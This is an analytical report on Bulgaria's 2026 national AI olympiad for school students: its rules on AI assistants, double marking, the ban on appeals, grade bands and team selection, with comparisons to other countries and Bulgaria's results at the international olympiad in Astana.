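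Finalists may have had to notice all these mistakes without help, because the Bulgarian regulation does not mention scores during the exam. In Beijing, contestants saw a provisional score after each submission, and the organisers used separate data for the final result. Without provisional scores in Plovdiv, a student whose validation data had leaked would have left thinking they had done very well.

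### Should students have had AI assistants?

The list of permitted websites excluded search engines and programming forums as well as chatbots. Many professional machine-learning developers now have an AI assistant write much of their routine code, and they often start from someone else's published solution. An exam without either seems to test an old way of working.

The ban could also be unfair to students with less programming practice. A student who understands overfitting may not remember the command that splits a table, while one from a school with a programming club has used it many times. Access to documentation solves much of this problem, because scikit-learn's documentation includes complete examples of text classification and six hours is long enough to look things up.

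The main argument for the ban is that if students can paste a task into an AI assistant and get back a good solution, the ranking shows very little about the students. Later in 2026, two AI models had perfect scores on the informatics olympiad problems that Vals AI uses as a test, and IOAI invited AI systems to attempt the 2026 olympiad's tasks without human help in its *AI Model Track*. The ranking would also depend on who had paid for the best assistant, unless the organisers gave everyone the same one.

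In 2025 the olympiad tried a compromise, letting contestants use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model built into the contest platform, with a limit on the length of each query. The rules banned every other chatbot and coding assistant. The organisers had planned to offer the larger GPT-4o so that contestants could find bugs, improve their code and ask questions. They ruled out DeepSeek R1, a stronger Chinese model, and anything more advanced as "too powerful for the educational objectives" of the contest.

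A weak assistant can supply a forgotten command, which reduces the disadvantage of students without a programming club, and it makes enough mistakes that students have to understand its answers. But the organisers have to decide again every year which model is weak enough. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and by 2026 free chatbots were far better, so students used to those would have to adjust to a much less reliable one. IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026) shows that the olympiad was still regulating this, as it lists language models and allowed websites among the topics in the technical rules.

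Allowing the rest of the internet would create other problems. The olympiad removed GitHub, where programmers share code, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions, partly to keep contestants from bringing in code from the at-home round. It also refused to allow the main site for new AI research papers, because some papers contain code and there would be too little time to read them properly. Plovdiv had no at-home round, but any site where people can post messages would let a student get outside help. Programming contests have set similar limits. AMT's *2025 AIO Rules and Requirements*, the rules for Australia's informatics olympiad, allowed documentation but banned forums, code-sharing sites and AI tools.

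The ban was the right decision for choosing an extended national team. A student who can solve these tasks alone can learn to use a weak assistant in a few days of training, whereas one who depends on an assistant would need much longer to learn what it had been doing for them. The ban fits less well with one of the contest's stated aims, motivating students to work with modern technology. The commission could serve that aim by letting students retry one of the tasks on the other day of the weekend, with a strong assistant and no points at stake. Students would then see how much of their six hours' work the assistant could do in twenty minutes, and where it went wrong.

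## How the work was marked, ranked and rewarded

### Two markers and an arbiter

Under МОН's regulation, two jury members independently mark each student's work in the final. If their marks for a task differ by 10 points or less (10% of the maximum), the student gets the mean. If they differ by more, a third person marks the work as arbiter, and that mark is final.

| First marker | Second marker | Difference | Student's mark |
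|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 80 | 8 | 76 |
| 70 | 80 | 10 | 75 |
| 69 | 80 | 11 | whatever the arbiter gives |
| 66 | 80 | 14 | whatever the arbiter gives |

The arbiter's mark can fall outside the range of the first two, so a task marked 66 and 80 could end up with 60 or 85. One person therefore decides the result for work that two others disagreed on. The commission could instead average the arbiter's mark with the closer of the other two, so that every result would reflect at least two people's judgement.

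The 10-point limit applies to each task separately, so disagreements within it can add up. If one marker gives a student 70 on each of the three tasks and the other gives 80, their totals are 210 and 240. No task goes to the arbiter, and the student gets 225.

Double marking three tasks for each of 100 finalists requires the jury to give 600 marks before any arbitration. At ten minutes each, this would take 100 hours, or ten hours per person for a jury of ten. The size of the jury is unclear. МОН's order appointing the commission provides for its seven members' pay and travel but doesn't mention the jury. The regulation does not stop commission members from marking the final, and some probably did.

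### Why people marked it at all

When students submit a file of predictions, a program can calculate the metric in seconds and in the same way for everyone. Sweden's qualifier used automatic scoring. The Bulgarian regulation mentions only human markers, although the commission may have told them in its marking criteria to use a metric for part of the mark.

A metric still has to become points. In the esports task from the previous section, the commission might give 0 points for the keyword rule's F1 of 0.53 and 100 points for an F1 of 0.90, with the points rising evenly in between. The best model in that example had an F1 of 0.82:

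(0.82 − 0.53) / (0.90 − 0.53) × 100 ≈ 78 points

Two markers who used this formula would always get the same number, so the arbiter would have no disagreement to settle. Having two markers is useful only if they also judge something else, such as the code.

Reading the code can show when a score misrepresents a student's work. Suppose a student builds the 0.82 model but accidentally sorts the table before adding the identifiers, so almost every prediction ends up next to the wrong article. The F1 falls to about 0.05, and the student gets no points under the formula, but a person reading the code can see that only one line is wrong. A reader can also catch a student who gets a high score without building a model. If there were only 100 new articles, a student could label them all by hand within an hour or two and get an almost perfect score.

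Two careful markers can disagree about how many points to deduct for one wrong line, and one might take off 10 while the other takes off 40. A marker who expects the standard solution may also undervalue an unusual one that works better and would score higher on a metric.

A reasonable compromise would be to award up to 80 points automatically and let the markers give up to 20 for the method. The student with the misplaced identifiers would still lose most of the points, but so would everyone else who made that mistake. Markers could then differ by at most 20 points on a task.

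### The ban on appeals

Students cannot appeal. The regulation makes the marks from the final, including any from the arbiter, "final and not subject to appeal and change".

There is a case for banning appeals, since two people have already marked the work without knowing whose it is. A successful appeal can also push another student out of the extended national team, and that student may have had an equally good reason to appeal but not done so. Students with confident parents or an experienced teacher would probably appeal more often. A ban also lets the commission finish the ranking quickly.

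Double marking catches disagreements between markers, but not mistakes that affect both of them or that happen after marking. If a student's program needs a library that is missing from the marking computer, both markers may see the program crash and give it 0. If the host mixes up two codes when restoring the names, two students get each other's results. Someone could also type 67 instead of 76 into the final table. The markers agree in all these cases, so nobody calls the arbiter. Read literally, the ban on changes would even prevent the commission from correcting an error it found itself.

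Small errors can matter because the best students' scores are often close. The top three eighth-graders in МОН's protocol of the 2024 German olympiad scored 97.5, 96.5 and 95 points. At a contest between Bulgarian language schools in March 2026, the difference between teams was one or two points out of 700, the chair of the schools' association told Аз-буки (2026).

Национална комисия по информатика's *Протокол N 1* (2026) records an error in the informatics commission's regulation. The commission had calculated each region's quota for the spring contests using the previous year's figure of 48 students on the national and extended teams, when the correct figure was 44. It was able to reopen the question in a five-day online discussion and vote in March 2026. The error did not involve marking, but it shows that even experienced organisers make mistakes, and a new commission could easily make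 a similar one when adding up the scores of more than 100 students.

Appeals can be limited in time and scope. Formulo's *Preliminary results of the qualifying round* (2025) describes a school contest that published provisional results along with the answers. Participants had until 26 December to email the organisers about technical errors or the marking criteria. They had to explain why they disagreed, and the organisers re-marked only the disputed task.

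Something similar would have worked in Bulgaria. The commission could have given students two days to see their marks for each task and report errors, and warned them that a new mark might be lower. The international olympiad was still five months away, so the delay would hardly have mattered. If this is too much work, the commission should at least allow corrections to codes, sums and files that would not open.

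### One ranking for the team and five for certificates

The commission adds up each student's points for the three tasks and ranks all the finalists together. This overall ranking determines who joins the extended national team and who receives the national distinctions. The commission then uses the same scores to rank the students within each grade from 8 to 12.

Certificates go to the top three in each of these five grade lists, 15 in all if nobody ties. Under the regulation, the jury can also give additional prizes at its discretion.

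A student can do well in one kind of ranking and get nothing from the other. An eighth-grader with 130 points might come 75th overall but third in the grade, and would get a certificate but no place on the extended team. A twelfth-grader with 215 points might come 12th overall but fifth in the grade, and would join the extended team without getting a certificate. This is reasonable, since the certificates are meant to encourage students and the team needs the highest scorers, but the ministry could easily give everyone on the extended team a certificate as well.

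The regulation has no rule for ties in the top three places. The ministry has let contestants share a place before, when it ranked one team first and three second in the final ranking of the 2024 Young Physicists' Tournament, a national team competition. Sharing places would be the simplest solution for the AI certificates too.

### How the grade bands work

The commission also gives the best finalists a grade on the scale that Bulgarian schools use, where 6.00 is the highest. It first calculates the mean score of the top three students in the overall ranking. The grade depends on how close a student comes to that mean:

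- 6.00 for at least 90% of it
- 5.75 for at least 85% but less than 90%
- 5.50 for at least 75% but less than 85%

Students below 75% do not get a grade. Here is how the bands work with two made-up sets of results:

| | Close result | Two students far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Top three scores | 280, 262, 238 | 290, 270, 190 |
| Mean of the top three | 260 | 250 |
| Points needed for 6.00 | 234 | 225 |
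| Points needed for 5.75 | 221 | 212.5 |
| Points needed for 5.50 | 195 | 187.5 |
| Grade of the student in third place | 6.00 | 5.50 |

In the close result, all three students get 6.00, and so would a fourth with 236 points. There is no limit on how many students can get the top grade. In the other result, the student in third place is 35 points short of a 6.00, because the two leaders' scores raise the mean.

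Some algebra shows how close the third student has to be. Call the top three scores *a*, *b* and *c*. The third student gets 6.00 if *c* is at least 0.9 × (*a* + *b* + *c*) / 3, which simplifies to:

*c* ≥ 3/7 × (*a* + *b*)

To get 6.00, the third-placed student needs at least six-sevenths, or about 86%, of the average of the top two scores. If those scores are 290 and 270, the third student needs at least 240 points. The winner always gets 6.00, since the highest of three scores cannot be below their mean. For everyone outside the top three, each extra 10 points the winner earns raises the score needed for 6.00 by 3 points.

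This system adjusts to the difficulty of the tasks. If the tasks were very hard and the top three scored 150, 140 and 130, a student would need only 126 points for a 6.00. With a fixed requirement of 270 out of 300, nobody would get a 6.00. The adjustment was a sensible precaution in the first year, when the commission had no earlier finals to help it judge how hard its tasks were.

The disadvantage is that a student's grade depends partly on how well two or three others did. A future twelfth-grader could get the same score as this year's laureates on equally hard tasks and miss the title because of one exceptional student. The commission could reduce this effect by using the mean of the top ten, but would then have to raise the percentages to keep the title equally hard to earn.

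The bands also make small differences in marking matter more. In the close result, the student given 210 points by the strict marker and 240 by the generous one would get a 5.50 on the first score and a 6.00 on the second. The average of 225 earns a 5.75.

Half a point in the winner's score can change another student's grade. Suppose two markers give the winner 91 and 92 for a task, so the mark is 91.5 instead of 91. The winner's total rises from 280 to 280.5 and the minimum for 6.00 rises from 234 to 234.15, so a student with exactly 234 points loses the top grade. The regulation has no rule on rounding, and it would be sensible to round the minimum down to the nearest half point.

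### What the awards bring

Students who get 6.00 become laureates of a national competition. The ministry gives them an official certificate of the title, but only in the school year in which they finish secondary school. An eighth-grader who earned the title in 2026 would normally have to wait until the 2029/2030 school year. By then, the commission's chair or the host school may have thrown away the student's work and score sheets, so the ministry needs its own permanent record of who earned the title.

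Twelfth-graders with 5.50 or 5.75 get an official note for university applications. Each university decides whether to accept it, so students should check before relying on it. The note could help at a faculty that wants students with machine learning experience. Younger students with the same grades do not get one, so a tenth-grader with 5.75 would have to earn the grade again in grade 12 for it to help with admission.

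Russia offers a much larger and more certain reward. Winners and prize-winners of its national AI olympiad get the full 100 points in the state informatics exam, according to the Moscow city news agency's *Двое школьников из Москвы стали призерами Всероссийской олимпиады по ИИ* (2026). In November 2026, 11 of the 60 finalists earned this benefit, out of about 69,000 applicants. An automatic benefit gives students a strong reason to enter and makes it easier to plan their university applications, but it also makes every mark more important. If Bulgarian universities start to give the competition much weight, the ban on appeals will become harder to justify.

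The top three students in the final may also qualify for a state scholarship for gifted children if the government's programme for gifted children includes the competition that calendar year and they meet the scholarship's other conditions. It is unclear whether the 2026 programme included it. The regulation probably means the top three overall, since it treats the rankings by grade as a basis for encouragement awards. It should make this explicit, because otherwise the top three in each grade, 15 students in all, could reasonably think they were eligible.

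Scholarships depend on a student's place and the laureate's title depends on points, so a student can get one without the other. In the first set of results above, a student in fourth place with 236 points would be a laureate but could not get the scholarship. In the second, the student in third place could qualify for a scholarship without being a laureate.

### The winners and scores of 2026

Web and news searches found no list of the 2026 winners and no record of their scores, schools or grades, so it is not possible to name the laureates or work out the real grade bands.

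The competition seems to have received little press attention. The 5–11 March issue of Аз-буки (2026), the first after the final, has no report on it, though it covers other students' successes. It gives most of a page to a Burgas student who won a European translation contest, and profiles a twelfth-grader from Sofia who won a technology industry award for a platform that uses AI to build websites.

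The ministry may well have published the results on its website, as it has done for other contests. Its protocol for the 2024 German olympiad gives students' full names, schools, towns and points. Its file for the Young Physicists' Tournament, which ended on 4 February 2024, is dated 7 February and lists the members of the extended team. If the ministry published a similar list for the AI competition, it should have removed the students' results when the school year ended. This could explain why no list can be found now, although copies of both 2024 documents are still available.

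The ministry could solve this problem without keeping students' names online. It could publish a permanent summary with the number of finalists in each grade, the average mark for each task, the top three scores and the score of the student in sixteenth place. Future entrants would then know roughly how well they had to do. Teachers could also see which tasks most students found too hard, and whether anyone from grade 8 or 9 had come close to making the team.

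## How sixteen students become a team of eight

### From the final to the minister's order

The 16 highest scorers in Plovdiv form the extended national team, along with anyone who ties for sixteenth place. If the student in 15th place has 174 points and the next three have 171 each, the team has 18 members. A student with 170.5 points does not qualify.

Under МОН's regulation, the extended team trains for up to 15 days. The commission approves the programme and picks the teachers, and the lessons must suit the format and requirements of the international olympiad. During the training, the students take two selection tests open only to the extended team. The eight students with the highest total scores across both tests become the national team.

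Points from the final in Plovdiv do not carry over, so a student who won it by 50 points starts level with the one who came sixteenth. The final matters again only if students tie for eighth place, in which case the one who did better in Plovdiv goes to the olympiad. Exact ties on the sum of two tests are rare.

The eight then train for up to 10 more days. The commission chooses team leaders from the people who taught the students, and proposes the students and leaders to the minister at least 15 working days before the olympiad. The minister then issues an order that makes the team official. The 2026 olympiad began on 2 August, so the deadline for the proposal was about 13 July. The regulation gives no grounds for rejecting a student, so the minister's approval is probably a formality.

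A student who gives up a place has to do so in writing, with a parent's or guardian's signature, within three days of the reason arising. A place on the extended team then goes to the next student in the ranking from the final, and a place on the team of eight goes to the next student in the ranking from the selection tests.

This works well in early spring but less well later. Someone who joins the extended team after the first selection test has no score for it. Someone who replaces a sick team member in July may have missed the last 10 days of training, which are only for the eight. The commission could invite the students in ninth and tenth place to that training as reserves.

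A bigger gap is that the regulation has no rule for students who are ill on the day of a test. If scores are simply added up, a missed test counts as zero, which would almost certainly keep even the best student off the team.

The regulation also doesn't specify the tests' length, number of tasks or maximum points. This matters because adding raw scores gives more weight to the test on which students' scores vary more. Suppose scores range from 80 to 95 on an easy test and from 20 to 90 on a hard one. A student with the lowest score on the easy test and 66 on the hard one would total 146 points and finish ahead of a student with the highest score on the easy test and 50 on the hard one, who would total 145. The commission could prevent this by rescaling the scores so that both tests have the same spread.

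### What is known about the 2026 team

Web and news searches found no list of the extended team, no dates or results for the selection tests, and no complete list of the final eight. Reports on the olympiad may well name the medalists, but they would not show who came ninth in the selection or by how much that student missed the team.

Both tests probably took place between March and the third week of June. Training could not start before the final ended on 1 March. In its issue of 25 June, Аз-буки (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rumen Radev had presented the national flag to the teams for nine international olympiads, including the one in AI. The commission had most likely chosen the eight by then. The olympiad also moved from Abu Dhabi to Astana, in Kazakhstan, during these months. AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad* (2026), an announcement of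 12 May by a Russian industry association, lists Astana as the venue.

The ministry should publish the selection results, using numbers in place of names for students who do not want to be named. The final's ranking determines who gets two weeks of training, and these two tests then determine who represents the country. Without the scores, nobody outside the commission can check that the right eight students went.

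### Should the final have counted?

Ignoring a six-hour exam can make the choice of team less accurate. We can illustrate by how much using a simple model with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose Maria and Petar are competing for eighth place, and Maria would average 3 points more than Petar over a very large number of tests. On any single test, luck moves each student's score up or down. The tasks may suit one of them, or a small bug may take an hour to find. Suppose these random errors are independent from test to test and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. About two-thirds of a student's scores would then fall within 10 points of their true level.

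Averaging several tests reduces the error, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the mean of *n* tests is 10/√*n*, or about 7.1 points for two tests. Both students have such an error, and the standard deviation of the gap between them combines the two:

√(7.1² + 7.1²) ≈ 10 points

Maria's lead in the two-test mean is therefore 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Petar gets the place if her lead falls below zero, which is more than 3/10 = 0.3 standard deviations below its average. In a normal distribution, this happens about 38% of the time. The probability is the same if the sum is used instead of the mean, since both rank the students in the same order.

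If the final counted as a third equal test, the standard deviation of the gap would fall to 10 × √(2/3), or about 8.2 points. Luck would then have to move against Maria by 3/8.2 ≈ 0.37 standard deviations, and Petar would win about 36% of the time. The same calculation gives the weaker student's chances for other gaps in skill:

| True gap between the students | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
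|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 42% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 points | 24% | 16% | 11% |
| 20 points | 8% | 2% | 1% |

For students as close as Maria and Petar, counting the final would correct about one decision in 40. Even with ten tests, Petar would have a 25% chance of being chosen over Maria, and reducing that to 10% would take 37 tests. No selection can reliably separate two students this close, but the team loses little if the slightly weaker one goes. A third test is more useful when the gap is about 10 points, because it then prevents about a third of the mistakes.

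All this assumes that the gap stays the same between the final and the selection tests. The best argument against counting the final is that students learn at different speeds, and fresh tests reward those who made progress in training. Someone from a school without a programming club may have had the most to learn. The olympiad is in August, so a student's ability after two weeks with good teachers matters more than their ability in February.

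The model supports this reply. Suppose Petar was 5 points better than Maria in Plovdiv, but she is 3 points better by the time of the selection tests. If only the two tests count, he still gets the place 38% of the time. If the final counts equally, he gets it 48% of the time, and the selection is hardly better than tossing a coin. Counting the final makes the choice more accurate only if Maria was at least 1.3 points ahead in Plovdiv. When two students are close, even a small change during training is enough to make the old result unhelpful.

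The commission's rule is therefore reasonable, but how well it works depends on when the tests are held and what they cover. Both take place during the 15 days of training, and a test on the third day would measure little progress, so it would be better to hold both near the end. If both tests rely heavily on images, a student who is weak in computer vision loses points twice, and the errors no longer cancel out as they do in the model.

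A third selection test would be better than counting the final. It would improve accuracy just as much without judging students by their level in February, and one bad day would hurt a student's chances less. More than 16 weeks passed between the final and the newspaper's report of the flag ceremony, so there was probably time for another test.

### The commission's overlapping roles

The commission that sets the problems for the final also trains the extended team, tests it and proposes the team of eight. It must report the team's results to the ministry within 10 working days after the olympiad.

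This can cause problems even if everyone is honest. A teacher who has written a selection task about finding objects in photographs will find it hard not to spend extra time on that subject in a week of lessons. If all 16 students attend the same lessons, nobody gains much of an advantage, but the test becomes a worse guide to how they would handle an unfamiliar task abroad.

So few Bulgarian students and teachers work on olympiad-level AI that a member of the commission will sooner or later have to judge a student they know well. The commission's chair, Yoan Salambashev, helped train eight students in 2024. At least one of them was in grade 10 at the time, according to Аз-буки, and would normally still have been at school and eligible in 2026. It is unclear whether that student entered, and there is no sign that anyone received special treatment.

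МОН's regulation has three protections against this, each with a gap.

The ban on paid coaching removes the worst conflict of interest, because a commission member cannot sell lessons to a family and then set the exam. It does not clearly cover a member whom a company or private school pays to teach the same students. It also applies only to commission members, and the commission can choose anyone to teach the extended team. Members have less reason to look for paid teaching because the ministry (МОН) pays them under its order appointing the commission.

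The international olympiad, IOAI, has stated that it neither runs nor charges for training camps outside its official programme, and that attending an independent camp has no effect on a student's selection. A paid camp can still help students prepare, so Bulgaria's free training for the whole extended team is valuable.

Commission members sign their conflict-of-interest declarations too early. They sign before the minister appoints the commission, which in this case meant before 29 December, when nobody could know which students would enter or reach the last 16. The regulation does not require a new declaration later, and it has no procedure for a member to step aside. A second declaration after the final, when the commission has the 16 names, would take each member five minutes.

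The final is marked anonymously, but the regulation requires neither anonymity nor double marking for the selection tests. Replacing names with codes would also be less effective there, because after two weeks in a room with 16 students, a teacher may recognise a student's work from habits such as giving variables one-letter names or always using the same kind of model.

The rule of adding two scores is probably a stronger protection than any of these. After marking, the commission cannot choose the student in ninth place because they seem more mature or work better in a team. It can influence the result only through what it puts in the tests and how it marks them. Automatic scoring on secret test data would remove most of its influence over marking. The commission could reduce its influence over content by taking one of the two tests from an outsider, such as a former contestant or the organisers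 of another country's selection.

Bulgaria has perhaps a few dozen suitable people, so it would be difficult to completely separate those who teach the students from those who test them. The international circle is also small. Elena Marinova, the olympiad's president and one of its founders, is also deputy chair of the board of the association of Bulgaria's science olympiad teams, and Аз-буки reported that she spoke at the flag ceremony. She opened Russia's selection camp by video in the same season. The rules give her no part in choosing Bulgaria's students.

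### How Romania, Poland and Russia chose their teams

Romania's national AI olympiad has a county stage, a national stage and a separate stage for selecting the team. The national stage took place at the Politehnica university in Bucharest on 17–20 April 2026, seven weeks after Bulgaria's final. According to HRIA, a Romanian AI research project that helped organise it, each grade had its own ranking, and the top students went on to national training teams.

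Like Romania, Bulgaria ranks each grade separately, but it uses those rankings only for certificates. If Romania also fills its training teams by grade, a promising 15-year-old there can train with the best students in the country without beating 18-year-olds. It is unclear whether Romania does this or how many students it trains.

Like Bulgaria, Poland began with a remote stage, but it held the next stage in four cities at once. The University of Wrocław's *3rd Artificial Intelligence Olympiad* (2026) reports 138 participants in Kraków, Poznań, Warsaw and Wrocław on 14–15 March. They worked from nine to four on both days, for a total of up to 14 hours, more than twice as long as the final in Plovdiv. A longer contest reduces the effect of luck on the results, and regional venues save students a journey across the country.

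Poland has about six times as many people as Bulgaria, so Bulgaria, with more than 100 students in Plovdiv to Poland's 138, was relatively generous with places at this level. How Poland chose its team from those 138 is harder to establish. The previous Polish edition found strong young contestants. Krzysztof Rojek, one of the students selected for Beijing in 2025, was in the equivalent of grade 10 and became world champion.

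Russia's selection is the best documented and the most different from Bulgaria's. Students could earn an invitation through good results in other contests, such as the national AI olympiad and company competitions. They then had to pass an online qualification to reach a selection camp. AI Alliance reported 164 candidates from 17 countries in the preliminary rounds, so not all of them were competing for the Russian team. Sixty students from 23 Russian cities attended the camp, where they solved 12 problems, spent more than 30 hours in competition rounds and heard 13 lectures. The organisers had named the eight team members by 12 May.

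Russia's published criteria for its IOAI team have a maximum of 800 points:

- Results at the camp are worth up to 600.
- Past olympiads are worth up to 100. A gold medal from the previous international olympiad brings 20, and a win in one of the smaller contests brings 5 or 10.
- The coaches' recommendation, together with a possible extra exam, is worth up to 100.

The coaches consider teamwork, English, initiative and how independently a student works. They can call students for the extra exam if they suspect cheating. If two students tie, the one with the better camp result goes ahead, so recent results matter most in Russia as well.

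| | Bulgaria | Romania | Poland | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages before the last selection | Online round, national final | County, national | Remote, regional; later stages unclear | Online qualification |
| Known number of students | More than 100 in the final | Unclear | 138 in the regional stage | 164 in preliminary rounds, some from other countries |
| Students in the last selection | 16 plus ties | Unclear | Unclear | 60 |
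| What decides the team | Sum of two tests | Team-selection stage | Unclear | Camp (75%), past contests (12.5%), coaches and extra exam (12.5%) |

The size of the last group affects how much one bad day can hurt a student's chances. If a student's true level is 10 points above the score needed for sixteenth place in Plovdiv, an error of the size assumed in the model would still keep them out 16% of the time. At 20 points above, the risk falls to 2%. A group twice the size of the team protects the clearly best students quite well, but it protects students who were near the cut-off and would have improved quickly less well. Russia, by comparison, trained more than seven students for each place.

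Bulgaria's national informatics commission (Национална комисия по информатика) raised its senior extended team from 12 to 16 students the year before, although its corrected figures for 2026 suggest that it then went back to 12. Each country can send only four students to the international informatics olympiad, so even a team of 12 has three candidates for each place, compared with two in AI. Inviting 24 students to the AI training would match that ratio. The extra eight would need beds, computers and teachers' time, but they would also include younger students who could return the next year with some experience.

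Thirty hours of competition also measure skill better than two tests. If 30 hours count as much as five six-hour exams, Petar's chance of beating Maria falls from 38% to 32%. The improvement is modest for such a close pair, but when the gap is 10 points, the weaker student's chance falls from 16% to 6%.

The points from coaches are harder to recommend. English and teamwork matter at an international contest, and the Bulgarian formula ignores both, but a coach's opinion can outweigh a lead of dozens of points from the camp. Russia's head coach, Alexander Gushchin, also prepared the camp's problems with his staff and helped announce the team. Bulgaria's commission already has many roles, and adding marks based on its members' impressions would remove the main limit on their influence.

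Russia's team of eight won seven gold medals and a bronze in Astana, according to AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026). Its selection method can explain only part of this result, since Russia has over 20 times as many people as Bulgaria and many more contests for finding talent. Bulgaria could easily copy Russia's long hours of competition by using more of the 15 training days for scored tasks.

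## The 2026 International Olympiad and how Bulgaria did

### From Abu Dhabi to Astana

The regulation gives the olympiad's location as Abu Dhabi and its dates as 2 to 8 August 2026. The dates were correct, but on 21 March, three weeks after the final in Plovdiv, IOAI (2026) told participating countries that it was moving the event to Kazakhstan because of the situation in the Middle East. It made the decision with the original host, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, as a precaution to keep contestants safe. The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026) reported that IOAI chose Kazakhstan for its safety, ease of travel, government support and experienced local organisers.

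Those organisers had 19 weeks. Bagdat Mussin, head of the country's competitive programming federation, spoke of preparing everything "in just four months" (Safin, 2026, *IOAI 2026*).

The move hardly affected how countries chose their teams, because the dates stayed the same, but it made travel harder to plan. At a meeting for participating countries on 30 June, IOAI had no final prices for special room requests, though it promised they would be under €100 per person per night. It was also still reminding people to fill in the visa form.

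### Two individual days and a robot contest

A country can send up to eight students in two teams of four. Many send fewer, and the average in Astana was between four and five. Under the 2025 rules, contestants had to be under 20, attend high school and live in the country they represented.

The students competed individually on 4 and 6 August, with a free day in between. In 2025 each contest day lasted six hours, with three tasks on the first day and two or three on the second. The first day's tasks extended problems that the teams had received about a month earlier to work on at home, while the second day's were new. The 2026 olympiad also had a home round, from 1 to 15 July. If its first day worked the same way, about half the contest tested what students had learned after their countries selected them.

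Two of the 2025 IOAI arrangements differed from those in Plovdiv. Team leaders had three hours before each contest to translate the tasks, under quarantine and without phones, so that students could read them in their own language as well as in English. IOAI also accepted appeals, which the ministry's regulation had not allowed in the national competition. Bulgarian students could therefore appeal in Astana, but only through their team leader. An international jury reviewed each appeal, and the new score could be lower than the old one.

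The Team Challenge was a separate contest in which teams programmed robots made by the company Galbot. All teams took part in a simulation on 3 August, and the best ten practised with real robots and competed in a final on 7 August. Safin lists three special awards, which went to New Zealand, Hong Kong and Brazil. It is unclear how Bulgaria did. Under the 2025 rules, the Team Challenge had its own trophies and did not affect medals.

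### How scores become medals

IOAI's *Contest Rules* for 2026 cover the same three contests as the 2025 rules: individual, team, and a simplified one for countries with little olympiad experience. The 2025 rules explain the scoring in detail, and the calculations below assume that the 2026 olympiad in Astana used the same method.

Each task is worth up to 100 points. A student's result on the task's metric becomes points through this formula:

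points = (student's result − baseline) / (top result − baseline) × 100

The baseline is the result of a simple solution that the organisers usually provide. The top result is the higher of two values: the best contestant's result and 90% of the result of the scientific committee's own near-optimal solution.

In the esports task from the section on the final, the keyword rule had an F1 of 0.53 and the best model had 0.82. If the committee's solution reached 0.90, then 90% of it is 0.81. If the best contestant reached 0.86, that becomes the top result, and the model with 0.82 earns:

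(0.82 − 0.53) / (0.86 − 0.53) × 100 ≈ 88 points

If the best contestant had reached 0.94 instead, the same model would have earned only 71 points.

One exceptionally high score on a task leaves the other students in the same order but narrows the gaps between their points, so the task counts for less in the total. This can decide who wins a medal. Suppose Petar is 30 points ahead of Maria on all the other tasks combined. On the last task, the baseline is 0.50, the committee's solution scored 0.80, Maria has 0.70 and Petar has 0.60.

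| Best contestant's result | Maria's points | Petar's points | Who is ahead overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 80 | 40 | Maria, by 10 |
| 1.00 | 40 | 20 | Petar, by 10 |

The 90% rule is meant to stop a weak result from earning full points just because nobody did better. It fails when the baseline is close to the committee's result. For example, if the baseline is 0.88 and the committee's solution scores 0.95, 90% of the committee's result is 0.855, which is below the baseline. If the best contestant reaches 0.89, an improvement of 0.01 over the baseline earns 100 points.

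AI systems that attempted the 2026 tasks could not lower students' rankings because IOAI (2026) planned to scale and rank the systems' scores separately.

A student's points on all tasks from both days add up to a total, and medals depend on rank:

- Gold goes to at least the top twelfth of contestants.
- Gold and silver together go to at least the top quarter.
- All medals together go to at least the top half.

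Ties at a cut-off can raise these numbers slightly. A student without a medal gets an honourable mention if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half of the contestants scored higher. The top three overall also receive trophies.

### A field of about 470 students

Sources disagree about how many students competed. Новосибирские новости's *Золото в Международной олимпиаде по ИИ завоевали 2 лицеиста из Новосибирска* (2026) reported that the Russian team faced 465 students from 105 countries. *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Turkey's state research council, TÜBİTAK, gives 473 students and 108 countries. The student counts may differ by eight because the first leaves out the eight Russians.

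The number of countries is less certain. Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) gives 103, while IOAI's list of registered countries and territories had 106 at the end of June. Radio Moldova's *Moldovan students win three medals at the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad* (2026) gives 131, but that is the number accredited to send a team, and many did not send one.

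Under the medal rules, 473 contestants would receive at least 40 golds, about 79 silvers and about 118 bronzes. The actual numbers were probably a little lower, because students in the simplified contest compete for other awards.

Artem Gorokhov of Russia won the individual contest, ahead of Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan and Shao Zixi of China. Russia also led the unofficial country ranking, followed by China, Poland and Romania. These are the medals of some of the teams:

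| Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total medals | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Poland | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Romania | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Turkey | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Unclear |
| Bulgaria | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Probably 8 |
| Moldova | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Kazakhstan came sixth, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026), which describes a year of preparation with several selection stages and training camps. Romania came fourth, according to Dumitrescu's *Romania comes in fourth at International Olympiad in AI with 8 medals* (2026).

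### Bulgaria's five award winners

Bulgaria won one silver medal, two bronzes and two honourable mentions. The association of the country's science olympiad teams announced the names, which appear in a report by the Bulgarian news agency Focus of 8 August 2026:

| Student | Grade | School | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Nedev | 12 | Mathematics and science high school, Haskovo | Silver |
| Mario Petkov | 12 | Vocational high school of electronics and chemical technologies, Pleven | Bronze |
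| Presiyan Georgiev | 12 | Sofia High School of Mathematics | Bronze |
| Kaloyan Ivanov | 12 | Vocational high school of computer programming and innovation, Burgas | Honourable mention |
| Aleksandar Slavov | 10 | Mathematics high school, Ruse | Honourable mention |

Ivanov and Slavov must each have placed in the top half on at least one day but not overall. If Bulgaria sent a full team of eight, the other three students received no award. Their names and all eight scores are hard to establish.

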